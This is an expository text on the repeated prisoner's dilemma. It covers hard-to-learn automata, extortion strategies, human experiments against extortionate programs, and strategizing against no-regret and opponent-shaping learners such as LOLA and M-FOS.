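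Mor and colleagues asked whether a more sensible automaton could be just as hard to learn. They considered automata with an agreement, which is a loop that gives both players chosen average payoffs. If the opponent departs from the agreement, the automaton enters a chain of punishment states in which it always defects. The opponent can't gain by forcing the automaton into a loop that is worse for the automaton's owner, because any such loop is worse for the opponent too.

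The way out of the punishment chain can also be a secret sequence of moves. Take an automaton with 40 states, half of them for the agreement and half for the punishment. An opponent that doesn't know which moves the agreement requires has to guess in each of the agreement's 20 states, with less than one chance in a million of guessing right every time. After its first mistake, it may have to search for up to a million rounds before it can try again. The automaton plays a fixed strategy that would be in equilibrium with the right reply, but the opponent needs exponential time to find that reply.

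Much of this difficulty comes from assuming that the opponent must guess at random. In Mor and colleagues' example, the agreement combines three rounds of mutual defection with two of mutual cooperation, which gives each player an average of 1.8 per round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An opponent would have no reason to expect this agreement. If the agreement were to cooperate in every round, an opponent that began by cooperating would follow it from the start. It would need the secret sequence only after a defection, and the punishment would then be almost as permanent as grim's.

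Mor and colleagues also describe a class of automata that is much easier to learn. An automaton belongs to this class if no other automaton can support the same agreement with fewer states, or with the same number of states in fewer blocks of identical states. They prove that the agreement in such an automaton contains at most one block of each kind of state, and that the only way out of the punishment chain is to cooperate for a certain number of rounds while the automaton defects. An opponent that makes a mistake can therefore return to the agreement by cooperating for long enough.

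There are fewer than 24*Q*³ automata of this kind with *Q* states. For 40 states that is about 1.5 million, compared with about 10¹⁴⁰ automata of all kinds. The opponent can therefore learn in polynomial time which one it faces. Mor and colleagues also give an explicit learning procedure for agreements in which the automaton's owner takes as much as it can while leaving the opponent a set minimum. The procedure includes periods of defection, so that a player that will never cooperate can't exploit a learner that is still trying to earn a return to cooperation.

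A weaker player that wants cooperation has good reason to choose a strategy whose reactions are quick to learn. Tit for tat earns it 3 a round from any patient opponent that works out how it reacts, which takes only one test defection. If the weaker player instead cooperates only after the opponent plays a secret sequence of 20 moves, an opponent that searches for the sequence gets 0.5 a round during the search and 3 afterwards. A search of L rounds is worthwhile only if δᴸ is above 1/5, so most opponents would rather defect, and the weaker player would get 1. A million-round punishment with a secret way out is no better, because tit for tat already deters a patient opponent with a single round of retaliation. In a game with 1% errors, an accident would also trigger the long punishment within about the first hundred rounds.

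Being hard to learn helps a player only if its strategy has a weakness that others could exploit, and even then the player needs to hide only that weakness. For example, a long seed keeps the forgiver's coin tosses secret, but an opponent can still learn from a few test defections that the forgiver usually retaliates.

People are quite good at recognising strategies this simple. In the experiments in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants saw records of play from a repeated prisoner's dilemma and built small automata to explain them. They successfully identified strategies that were unconditional, punished defection or counted rounds. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, they tended to choose one that punishes. If opponents in a real game think the same way, even an unconditional cooperator may avoid exploitation for a while, because opponents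 will suspect that it punishes defection and hesitate to test it.

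## How a predictable player can hold out for the larger share

A weaker player whose reactions are easy to learn can hold out for more than an equal share. If it knows that the stronger player will study it and then play the best reply, it can choose a strategy against which the stronger player does best by accepting very little. This works only if the weaker player sticks to its strategy whatever happens and the stronger player can find that out. Being predictable then helps the weaker player, because the stronger player can work out that resisting would lower its own score.

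### Choosing a strategy for the opponent to learn

Gilboa and Samet subtitled their 1989 paper "The Tyranny of the Weak" after the possibility that a predictable player can hold out for the larger share. The stronger player in their model has a dominant strategy against connected automata, which in the long run does as well as the best reply to whichever automaton it faces.

A player with a dominant strategy has no reason to use any other, which makes it predictable too. The weaker player can therefore treat the choice of an automaton as a choice from a price list:

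| Weaker player's strategy | Stronger player's best reply | Stronger player's average | Weaker player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 5 | 0 |
| Tit for two tats | Alternate | 4 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| The ten-state automaton described below | Always cooperate | 1.2 | 4.2 |

Gilboa and Samet showed that in some games the weaker player can use the stronger one's dominant strategy to "blackmail" it in this way. The weaker player only needs to know that the stronger one will find and use the best reply, and doesn't need to predict its individual moves.

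### A ten-state example

As long as its opponent cooperates, the automaton in the last row, for example, repeats a cycle of five moves: cooperate, cooperate, defect, defect, defect. If the opponent defects, the automaton defects until the opponent has cooperated five times in a row, and then starts the cycle again. It needs five states for the cycle and five to count the cooperative moves.

A stronger player that always cooperates gets 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0 in each cycle, an average of 1.2. The weaker player gets 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5, an average of 4.2.

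Checking that cooperation is the best reply only requires comparing the eleven loops that visit no state twice. One is steady cooperation. Five consist of a single defection at some point in the cycle, followed by the five cooperative moves that restart it. The other five never leave the punishment states.

| Stronger player's behaviour | Length of loop | Stronger player's points | Stronger player's average | Weaker player's average |
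|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 5 | 6 | 1.20 | 4.20 |
| Defects in the cycle's 1st round | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 4.17 |
| Defects in the 2nd round | 7 | 8 | 1.14 | 4.00 |
| Defects in the 3rd round | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| Defects in the 4th round | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 4.11 |
| Defects in the 5th round | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 4.20 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The four remaining loops consist of one to four cooperative moves during the punishment and then a defection that resets the count. Each yields 1 point over two to five rounds, or at most 0.5 points a round.

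The most tempting deviation earns 3 points in the first round of the cycle and 5 in the second. The deviator must then cooperate for five rounds, earning nothing, to end the punishment, so the average is 8/7, or about 1.14 points a round. A punishment that ended after four cooperative moves would be too short, because the same deviation would then average 8/6, or about 1.33.

The weaker player could save four states by punishing the first defection forever, as grim does. But the stronger player might defect once to see what happens, and both would then get 1 per round for the rest of the game. If the weaker player allows a return to the cycle, the stronger player can try every deviation in the table and learn that none leaves it better off.

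The stronger player also has to be patient. If its discount factor is below about 0.95, it does better by taking the 5 points in the second round and defecting from then on. For tit for tat, a discount factor of 2/3 is enough.

A larger automaton can demand slightly more. With fifteen states, the weaker player could cooperate three times and defect five times in each cycle, and require seven cooperative moves after a defection. The stronger player would average 1.125 and the weaker player 4.25. The stronger player's security level limits any automaton's average to 13/3, or about 4.33.

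### Why this fails in zero-sum games

Gilboa and Samet proved the opposite for repeated zero-sum games, where the stronger player has a strategy that drives the weaker player's long-run payoff down to its security level, whichever finite automaton the weaker player chooses, connected or not. In matching pennies, a player that cannot randomize can guarantee itself nothing better than a loss, and the automaton eventually loses every round.

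The ten-state automaton works because both players prefer the cycle to mutual defection, which gives each of them 1. The cycle gives the stronger player 1.2 and the weaker player 4.2. No such arrangement exists in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The weaker player also can't make threats in matching pennies, because it can't reward or punish an opponent that predicts its moves.

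### Extortion by a committed player

In the ten-state example, the weaker player gets the larger share because it commits first and the stronger player adapts. If these roles are reversed, the stronger player can get the larger share instead.

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found an especially simple kind of strategy for holding out for the larger share. The player cooperates with a probability that depends only on the result of the last round. In one of their examples, this probability is 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating with a defector, 7/26 after defecting on a cooperator and 0 after mutual defection.

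A player's surplus is the amount by which its average payoff exceeds 1. Against this strategy, the opponent's surplus is a third of the extortioner's, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, but a shorter proof uses a result of Akin's, which Wang and Lin (2017) also use in *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

The expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next is the probability that it will cooperate in the next round, minus 1 if it cooperated in the last one. Over a long game these changes average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever.

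| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Expected change | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In every row, the number in the last column is 26 times the expected change. The changes average zero over a long game, so the numbers in the last column do too, which means the extortioner's average surplus is three times the opponent's.

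If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in 4/11. It averages 41/11, or 3.73, and the opponent averages 21/11, or 1.91. An opponent that cooperates less often does worse, as these averages for opponents who choose each move at random show:

| Opponent's rate of cooperation | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
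| 25% | 1.83 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| 75% | 3.20 | 1.73 |
| 100% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

An opponent that cares only about its own score should therefore cooperate fully, even though each point it adds to its own average adds three to the extortioner's.

Press and Dyson give a formula for other levels of extortion. If the extortioner demands χ times the opponent's surplus and the opponent cooperates fully, the extortioner averages (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the opponent (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). For χ = 16, these are 4.2 and 1.2, as in the ten-state example. As χ grows, the extortioner's average approaches 13/3 and the opponent's approaches 1, so the opponent has less and less reason to cooperate.

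Against the ten-state automaton, an opponent gains nothing by cooperating occasionally after a defection, so it must discover that five cooperative moves in a row are worth making. Extortion, by contrast, rewards every small increase in cooperation. In Press and Dyson's simulations with χ = 5, an opponent that made small changes and kept those that raised its score always reached the maximum, with 1.59 points a round to the extortioner's 3.94.

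A related strategy fixes the opponent's score. For example, a player can cooperate with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.2 after mutual defection and 0.4 after either of the other outcomes. Its opponent then averages exactly 2, however it plays. Press and Dyson showed that a player can fix the opponent's score at any level from 1 to 3 but can't fix its own. The player's own score still depends on the opponent's moves, and in this example it averages 3.67 against an opponent that always cooperates and 0.75 against one that always defects.

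### Winning the match and scoring well

An extortioner never ends up with a lower long-run average payoff than its opponent. Wang and Lin call such strategies "invincible" and found that a strategy that remembers one round is invincible exactly when it never cooperates after mutual defection and its chances of cooperating after the two unequal outcomes add up to at most 1. In the example above, these chances add up to 1/2 + 7/26, or about 0.77.

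Many strategies pass this test, including tit for tat and constant defection, but passing it doesn't make a strategy profitable. Two extortioners with χ = 3 can't both have three times the other's surplus unless both surpluses are zero, so they average 1 each. Against tit for tat, an extortioner's average also falls to 1, because eventually both players defect in the same round and neither cooperates again.

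Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected to claims that extortion had overthrown tit for tat. Extortion does well against a single opponent that adapts to it, whereas tit for tat succeeded in tournaments with many opponents. Shulman cited a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran with about 20 strategies, including an extortioner that demanded twice its opponent's surplus. The extortioner won more matches than any strategy except constant defection but came second to last in total points.

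### What a longer memory can't do

Remembering a thousand rounds does not help a player get around an extortioner that remembers only one. Press and Dyson showed that some strategy that remembers only one round would give each player the same long-run average as the thousand-round strategy.

Suppose the player with the long memory looks back over the last thousand rounds after each instance of mutual cooperation, and as a result cooperates 90% of the time. The extortioner doesn't remember those rounds, so it cooperates with probability 11/13 in every such case. The outcomes of the next round therefore occur in the same proportions as if the opponent had cooperated at random with probability 90%. A fixed probability can likewise replace the opponent's long-memory rule after each of the other three outcomes, which gives four probabilities in all.

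Press and Dyson concluded that the player with the shortest memory "sets the rules of the game". Changing strategy quickly doesn't help the other player either. They proved that an opponent that changes its probabilities on every move gets the same result as one that always uses suitable averages of them.

The theorem is narrower than this conclusion suggests, because it applies only to long-run averages against a player that keeps to one short-memory strategy. It also doesn't show that having a short memory is an advantage. An unconditional cooperator remembers nothing and gets 0 against a constant defector, and a long memory helps a player notice when its opponent's probabilities change. To find the short-memory equivalent of its own strategy, a player would have to play or simulate the game long enough to measure the averages.

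The theorem also assumes that only the shared recent history links the two players' next moves. The predictable forgiver breaks this condition. Its moves appear to depend only on the previous round, but a program generates its coin tosses, so they also depend on the seed and the round number. An opponent that has recovered the seed can exploit this, so a short memory doesn't protect a player whose coin tosses its opponent can predict.

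### People facing extortion

Unlike an extortion program, people remember more than one round, but in theory they should still give in to it if they want the most money. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this with 60 biology students, each of whom played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing against a computer.

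Two of the programs were extortioners. The strong one demanded three times the student's surplus and the mild one demanded one and a half times. The other two were generous: they cooperated after mutual cooperation, sometimes forgave defections and took the larger loss whenever cooperation was incomplete. The students earned real money, at 10 euro cents a point, according to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data. In points per round, the programs did as follows:

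| Program | Students | Program's average | Predicted average if the student always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 2.08 | 3.31 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 2.35 | 3.00 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

The extortioners outscored their opponents but earned less than the generous programs, and none of the four came close to 3. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortioners and 67.7% against the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

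Refusing to cooperate also lowered the students' own scores. They earned about 1.3 points a round against the strong extortioner, while steady cooperation would have earned them about 1.9. For every 10 percentage points by which a student cooperated less, the strong extortioner lost 0.29 points a round and the student lost 0.11.

Hilbe and colleagues think that a wish for fairness played a part, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced them. The researchers doubt that the students had too little time to learn, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives to cooperate. But the generous programs also cooperated more, and students cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22.0% of rounds after it had defected. A habit of reciprocating could therefore have produced much of the difference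 in the students' cooperation, even if they did not judge the extortioner to be unfair.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test with 256 students and the two strong programs. Games lasted 60 or 500 rounds, and only some of the students knew they were playing a computer. When the students didn't know, the generous program again earned more, and its lead was larger in the longer games. When they did know, the two programs earned about the same in 60-round games.

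The extortionate program outscored the generous one only when the students knew they were playing a computer and had 500 rounds. It then averaged 2.94, compared with 2.26 for the generous program. Students facing extortion cooperated in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. In the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, slightly more than mutual cooperation pays, while its opponents, by the threefold relation, must have averaged about 1.7. The extortioner was exploiting them by then, but this took over 400 rounds to develop, and its average was still well below the predicted 3.73.

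It makes sense for people to stop resisting a machine if they believe that resistance won't change its strategy. Wang and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people don't expect a computer to be fair. Their experiment can't distinguish between these two reasons, and they leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human with a fixed strategy.

Later experiments studied people as extortioners. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to get a larger share but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse.

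Bargaining power also helps. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players in the stronger position behaved like extortioners when partners could be replaced. These 13 averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the other 16 and their partners both averaged 22.1. The players chose whether to extort, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of partners they had. Their advantage was in power rather than computation, and it gave their partners a reason to accept a bad deal.

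### Whether better prediction can harm a player

The stronger player's ability seems to put it at a disadvantage against the ten-state automaton. If the stronger player couldn't work out the best reply, the weaker player would have less reason to make such a large demand. Decision theorists disagree about whether a fully rational player can be disadvantaged in this way, and they often discuss the question using a simpler game.

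Soares and Fallenstein described a game in 2015 that they credited to Slepnev. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes their account. A human and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives its own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The machine can simulate the human perfectly, and the human knows this.

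The human reasons that if they write 9, the machine will foresee this and write 1, since 1 dollar is better than nothing. So the human writes 9 and gets 9 dollars. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power could harm the machine in this way. The machine in their example follows updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to act on the policy that would have been best to choose in advance, so one might have expected it to avoid this outcome.

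The machine's predictions needn't be perfect. In the post's smaller version of the game, each player asks for 1 or 2 dollars, and both get nothing if they ask for more than 3 in total. Asking for 1 guarantees the human 1 dollar. Asking for 2 succeeds if the machine foresees it and so asks for 1, which earns the human 2*p* dollars on average if the machine is right with probability *p*. The human should therefore ask for 2 whenever the machine is right more than half the time.

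A predictable player can't hold out for more in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because the other player's best reply to either move is to defect. One commenter on the post makes this point and adds that the game in the post is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who foresees that the other won't swerve has to swerve to avoid a crash.

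In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, a choice between whole strategies can be a game of Chicken. Suppose each player can either use the ten-state automaton or always cooperate. If both use the automaton, each treats the other's defection in round 3 as a violation, and both defect from then on.

| | Opponent uses the automaton | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the automaton** | 1, 1 | 4.2, 1.2 |
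| **Always cooperates** | 1.2, 4.2 | 3, 3 |

As in Chicken, each player wants to hold out if the other will give way, and to give way if the other will hold out. The first player to commit to holding out gets 4.2.

Those who think that extra computing power can't harm a rational player reply that the player can leave it unused and do whatever a less capable player could do. The machine in the number game could ignore its forecast and write 5, or even 9, and a stronger player could ignore its calculations and play tit for tat.

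The reply works only if the opponent knows or expects that the player will refuse. If the human has already written 9, expecting the machine to give way, a machine that ignores its forecast and writes 5 gets nothing instead of 1 dollar. If the human knows in advance that the machine will write 5 whatever happens, the human's best answer is 5, and the machine gets 5 dollars.

The same distinction explains the harm to the machine, which loses money because of its reputation for predicting the human's number and then giving way. Once the human has chosen a number, knowing it can only help the machine. If the human didn't know about the machine's ability and wrote 3, the machine could write 7.

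A stronger player that refuses the ten-state automaton's terms by playing tit for tat gets 1 point a round instead of 1.2, and the weaker player gets 1 instead of 4.2. If the weaker player can't change its strategy, the stronger player gives up 0.2 a round for nothing. Press and Dyson make the same point about an extortioner that has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch". But if the weaker player can still change its strategy, refusal may lead it to accept mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 points a round. Refusal is then worthwhile for a patient player if the chance of success is above one in ten. *Outlearning extortioners* calls strategies that hold out against extortion "unbending".

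The stronger player must also make its refusal believable. Another commenter on the post notes that making oneself less intelligent to gain this advantage raises the same problems as any other attempt at commitment. The weaker player may already have committed, or may not believe that an opponent able to calculate the best reply will keep refusing to play it. If both players commit to holding out, they get 1 each.

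A record of earlier games can make a refusal believable. Heller and Winter (2013), in *Rule Rationality*, study the advantages of following one rule of thumb across different games when opponents may observe it. A stronger player known to refuse every unequal deal would lose 0.2 a round against the ten-state automaton, so its refusal would look irrational in any single game. But whenever a later opponent hears of the rule and offers mutual cooperation instead, the player gains an extra 1.8 a round, which makes up for nine refusals of the same length.

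## Opponents that learn during the game

Every opponent so far has followed one strategy throughout the game. A weaker player can also change its strategy as it sees how well different moves have done. The stronger player can exploit this too, because the weaker player's learning rule stays the same even while its strategy changes. If the stronger player knows that rule, it can choose its moves based on what they will teach the weaker player.

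### No-regret learners

A player's regret is the gap between its score and what it would have scored by repeating the best single action every round, if the opponent had made the same moves. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

One common no-regret learner uses multiplicative weights. It gives each action a weight and, after each round, multiplies that weight by, say, 1.1 for every point the action would have earned. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight.

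In matching pennies, this learner is almost safe even from an opponent who knows its rule. Either heads or tails would have averaged at least 0 against the opponent's actual moves, so the learner can't lose more than its regret. If it tunes its multiplier to the length of the game, a bound in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) limits its loss to at most 0.033 points a round over 10,000 rounds. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) gives strategies for zero-sum games that win as much as such limits allow, up to a constant factor. The learner still needs true randomness, or its opponent could predict every move.

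In games that aren't zero-sum, the stronger player may be able to win much more. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, measure its gain against the Stackelberg value of a single round. This is the most it could earn by announcing a mix of actions in advance and letting the other player choose the best reply. Against any no-regret learner, the stronger player can average as close to this value as it likes by playing such a mix in every round, because the learner gradually finds the best reply. (They assume that the learner has no dominated actions.)

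Sometimes the stronger player can do better by changing its behaviour partway through. In this version of their example, the stronger player chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The stronger player wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it announces Bottom with a probability above 1/2, the learner's best reply is Middle. If the probability is 1/2 or lower, the stronger player's average payoff when the learner plays Right is 0 or less.

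Suppose instead that the stronger player plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, let the learner always choose the action that would have earned the most so far.

| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

The learner chooses Right for the last 450 rounds, because Middle's total is still low from the first half of the game. The stronger player gets 2 points in each of those rounds, for an average of 0.9 over the whole game. The same plan works against multiplicative weights and any other "mean-based" learner, meaning one that rarely chooses an action whose total is well below the highest.

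The learner ends with no regret, because no single action would have scored more than its total of 0. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) also points out that a learner in this game can be exploitable without building up large regret.

### Why swap regret limits the gain

Swap regret is a stricter test. For each action, it measures how much more a different action would have earned in the rounds when the learner chose that action. In the example, the learner chose Right in 450 rounds and would have earned one more point in each by choosing Middle. Its swap regret is therefore 450 points, although its ordinary regret is zero.

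A no-swap-regret learner keeps this figure small compared with the length of the game. Hartline describes how to build one by running a separate no-regret learner for each action. Each learner gives more weight to rounds in which the player was more likely to choose its action. When the player in the example starts choosing Right, the learner for Right has almost no old results to outweigh. It soon finds that Middle is better, and the stronger player starts losing 2 points a round.

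Deng and colleagues prove that no strategy can average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. If the learner has almost no swap regret, then in the rounds where it chose Left, for example, Left was close to the best reply to the stronger player's mix of moves in those rounds. The stronger player could have announced that mix in advance, so its average in those rounds can't be much above the Stackelberg value. The same holds for every other action.

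*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner whose swap regret stays high, there is a game in which an opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value.

### No-regret learners in the prisoner's dilemma

A learner with only two actions has no swap regret if it has no regret. The possible swaps are to replace its defections with cooperation, its cooperative moves with defection, or both. The gain from doing both is the sum of the other two gains, and a no-regret learner keeps each of those small.

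In the prisoner's dilemma, the result is easy to see directly. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting would have earned the learner 2 more points in every round in which it cooperated with a cooperator, and 1 more in every round in which it cooperated with a defector. Each cooperative move therefore adds to its regret, so it can cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds. For the multiplicative-weights learner with a multiplier of 1.1, the chance of cooperating falls as follows:

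| Rounds played | If the opponent always defects | If the opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 20 | 13% | 2% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 0.007% |

Cooperating with this learner makes it defect sooner. The stronger player's best reply is to defect in every round, which loses it no points immediately and slows the learner's drift towards defection. The learner then cooperates about 7.5 times on average over 1,000 rounds, and each time the stronger player gets 4 points more than it would from mutual defection. Those 30 extra points raise its average only from 1 to 1.03 a round, so complete knowledge of the learning rule adds almost nothing to its score here.

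The learner gives up many points for this safety. Against tit for tat, it also ends up with about 1 point a round, when it could have had 3 by cooperating. Regret doesn't measure this loss, because it is calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. After a long run of mutual defection, that calculation gives cooperating 0 points a round and defecting 1.

A learner can avoid this mistake by choosing among whole strategies instead of single moves, but then the stronger player can exploit the learner. For example, the learner might pick a strategy for each block of 100 rounds, while the stronger player uses the ten-state automaton that demands the larger share and restarts it at the beginning of each block.

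| Learner's strategy for the block | Learner's average | Stronger player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.20 | 4.20 |
| Always defect | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Tit for tat | 1.03 | 1.08 |

A no-regret learner with these three options eventually chooses unconditional cooperation in nearly every block, and the stronger player then averages close to 4.2 a round. This is an example of Deng and colleagues' first result, that the stronger player gets what it could have earned by announcing its strategy in advance.

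### How hard it is to plan against a learner

The best play against a no-regret learner is obvious in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but not in games with many actions. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) studies a player that knows both players' payoffs and knows that its opponent uses multiplicative weights. The paper proves that no polynomial-time method can come close to the best possible score in every such game, unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). In the hardest games, the shortfall is at least a fixed amount per round.

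Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to a wide range of mean-based learners and to a stronger player that may randomize its moves. They start from the hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them. In their game, the stronger player can "activate" a point by raising the running total of a matching action. When the learner switches to that action, the stronger player collects a reward until the total falls again. Other actions limit the reward if the stronger player activates two linked points. A player that could find a nearly best sequence of moves could therefore solve the network problem.

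These are worst cases, in games where the number of actions grows with the number of rounds. Assos and colleagues thought a stronger assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, might extend their result to smaller games. AI models refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so extending the result would need a different assumption. Planning is easy in zero-sum games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the stronger player gets close to the best possible score just by choosing the best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round.

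If the stronger player doesn't know the learner's payoffs, it must also experiment to learn them. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) points out that mean-based learners are slow to forget earlier play. Each experiment has to outweigh that history before the learner's response reveals anything new.

### Learners that follow a gradient

Many learning programs adjust their strategy in small steps. For example, a program might play a memory-one strategy and, after each game, change its probabilities of cooperating in the direction that would have raised its score fastest. Such a program is a "naive" learner if it treats its opponent's strategy as fixed when it makes these changes. "Opponent shaping" means choosing one's own strategy partly for its effect on the opponent's later adjustments.

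The experiments with learning opponents use payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, so a player exploits its opponent if it averages more than −1 while the opponent averages less. With these payoffs, cooperating instead of defecting on a move lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 2.

Suppose a naive learner cooperates with the same probability in every round. The stronger player cooperates with probability *p* if the learner has just cooperated, and *q* if it has just defected. Each extra time the learner cooperates, it loses 1 point but raises the chance that the stronger player cooperates in the next round by *p* − *q*, which is worth 2(*p* − *q*) points. The learner will therefore come to cooperate more often if *p* − *q* is above 1/2 and less often if it is below.

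*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a shaping method that builds this effect into a player's own learning. A naive learner tries to raise its payoff against the opponent's current strategy, whereas a LOLA player does so against the strategy the opponent will have after its next learning step.

The difference shows up at once in the example. Let all three probabilities start at 1/2 and let the opponent take steps of size 1. The table gives the direction and relative size of the stronger player's next adjustment:

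| Probability | Effect on own payoff now | Effect through the opponent's learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, cooperating after cooperation | −0.5 | +4 | +3.5 |
| *q*, cooperating after defection | −0.5 | −4 | −4.5 |

A naive learner would lower both probabilities, since cooperating reduces its score. LOLA instead moves towards tit for tat, raising *p* and lowering *q* because both changes make the opponent's next step more cooperative.

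The stronger player could shape this opponent more profitably than with tit for tat by setting *q* to 0 and *p* just above 1/2. The learner would still end up cooperating in every round, but the stronger player would cooperate in only about half of them. The stronger player would average about −0.5 and the learner about −2, the learner's security level. This resembles extortion, in that the stronger player gives the learner the smallest reward that keeps it cooperating.

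### Shaping agents in the prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA against naive learners, copies of itself and a second-order version built on the assumption that its opponent uses LOLA. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) later tested M-FOS, a method that looks much further ahead. The first four rows come from Foerster and colleagues and the last three from Lu and colleagues.

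| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Two naive learners end up defecting almost all the time. LOLA outscores a naive learner but doesn't exploit it, because LOLA averages a lower score than it would get from mutual cooperation, and the naive learner scores higher than it would against another naive learner. M-FOS exploits naive learners, which score less than they could have by always defecting.

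M-FOS treats each complete game as one move in a larger game of 100 rounds of learning. After each game, it uses both players' latest strategies to choose its own for the next. Against a naive learner, it plays tit for tat until the learner is cooperative enough, then alternates between an extortion-like strategy and defection. The learner adjusts in small steps that always lag behind these changes, so its average payoff can fall below its security level.

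Lu and colleagues also tested a faster learner, which sees M-FOS's next strategy in advance and calculates the best reply to it. This opponent did better, and M-FOS averaged −0.71 against it by using something close to extortion.

M-FOS could read its opponent's exact probabilities and trained on thousands of fresh copies of the same kind of learner, which a player in a single long match couldn't do. Its success against LOLA also depended on the training method. Lu and colleagues used two methods and reported the better result for each opponent. With the method that did worse against LOLA, M-FOS and LOLA averaged −1.03 and −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation.

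LOLA also needs its opponent's exact probabilities, unless it estimates them from play. Foerster and colleagues tested both versions in the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins. Each player has a colour and loses 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of that colour. LOLA players took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when given each other's settings, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them.

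### When both players shape each other

Two LOLA players usually learn tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma, and experiments suggest that neither gains by switching to second-order LOLA. But each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this arrogance, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces some of LOLA's failures to players that press ahead because they expect their opponent to give way.

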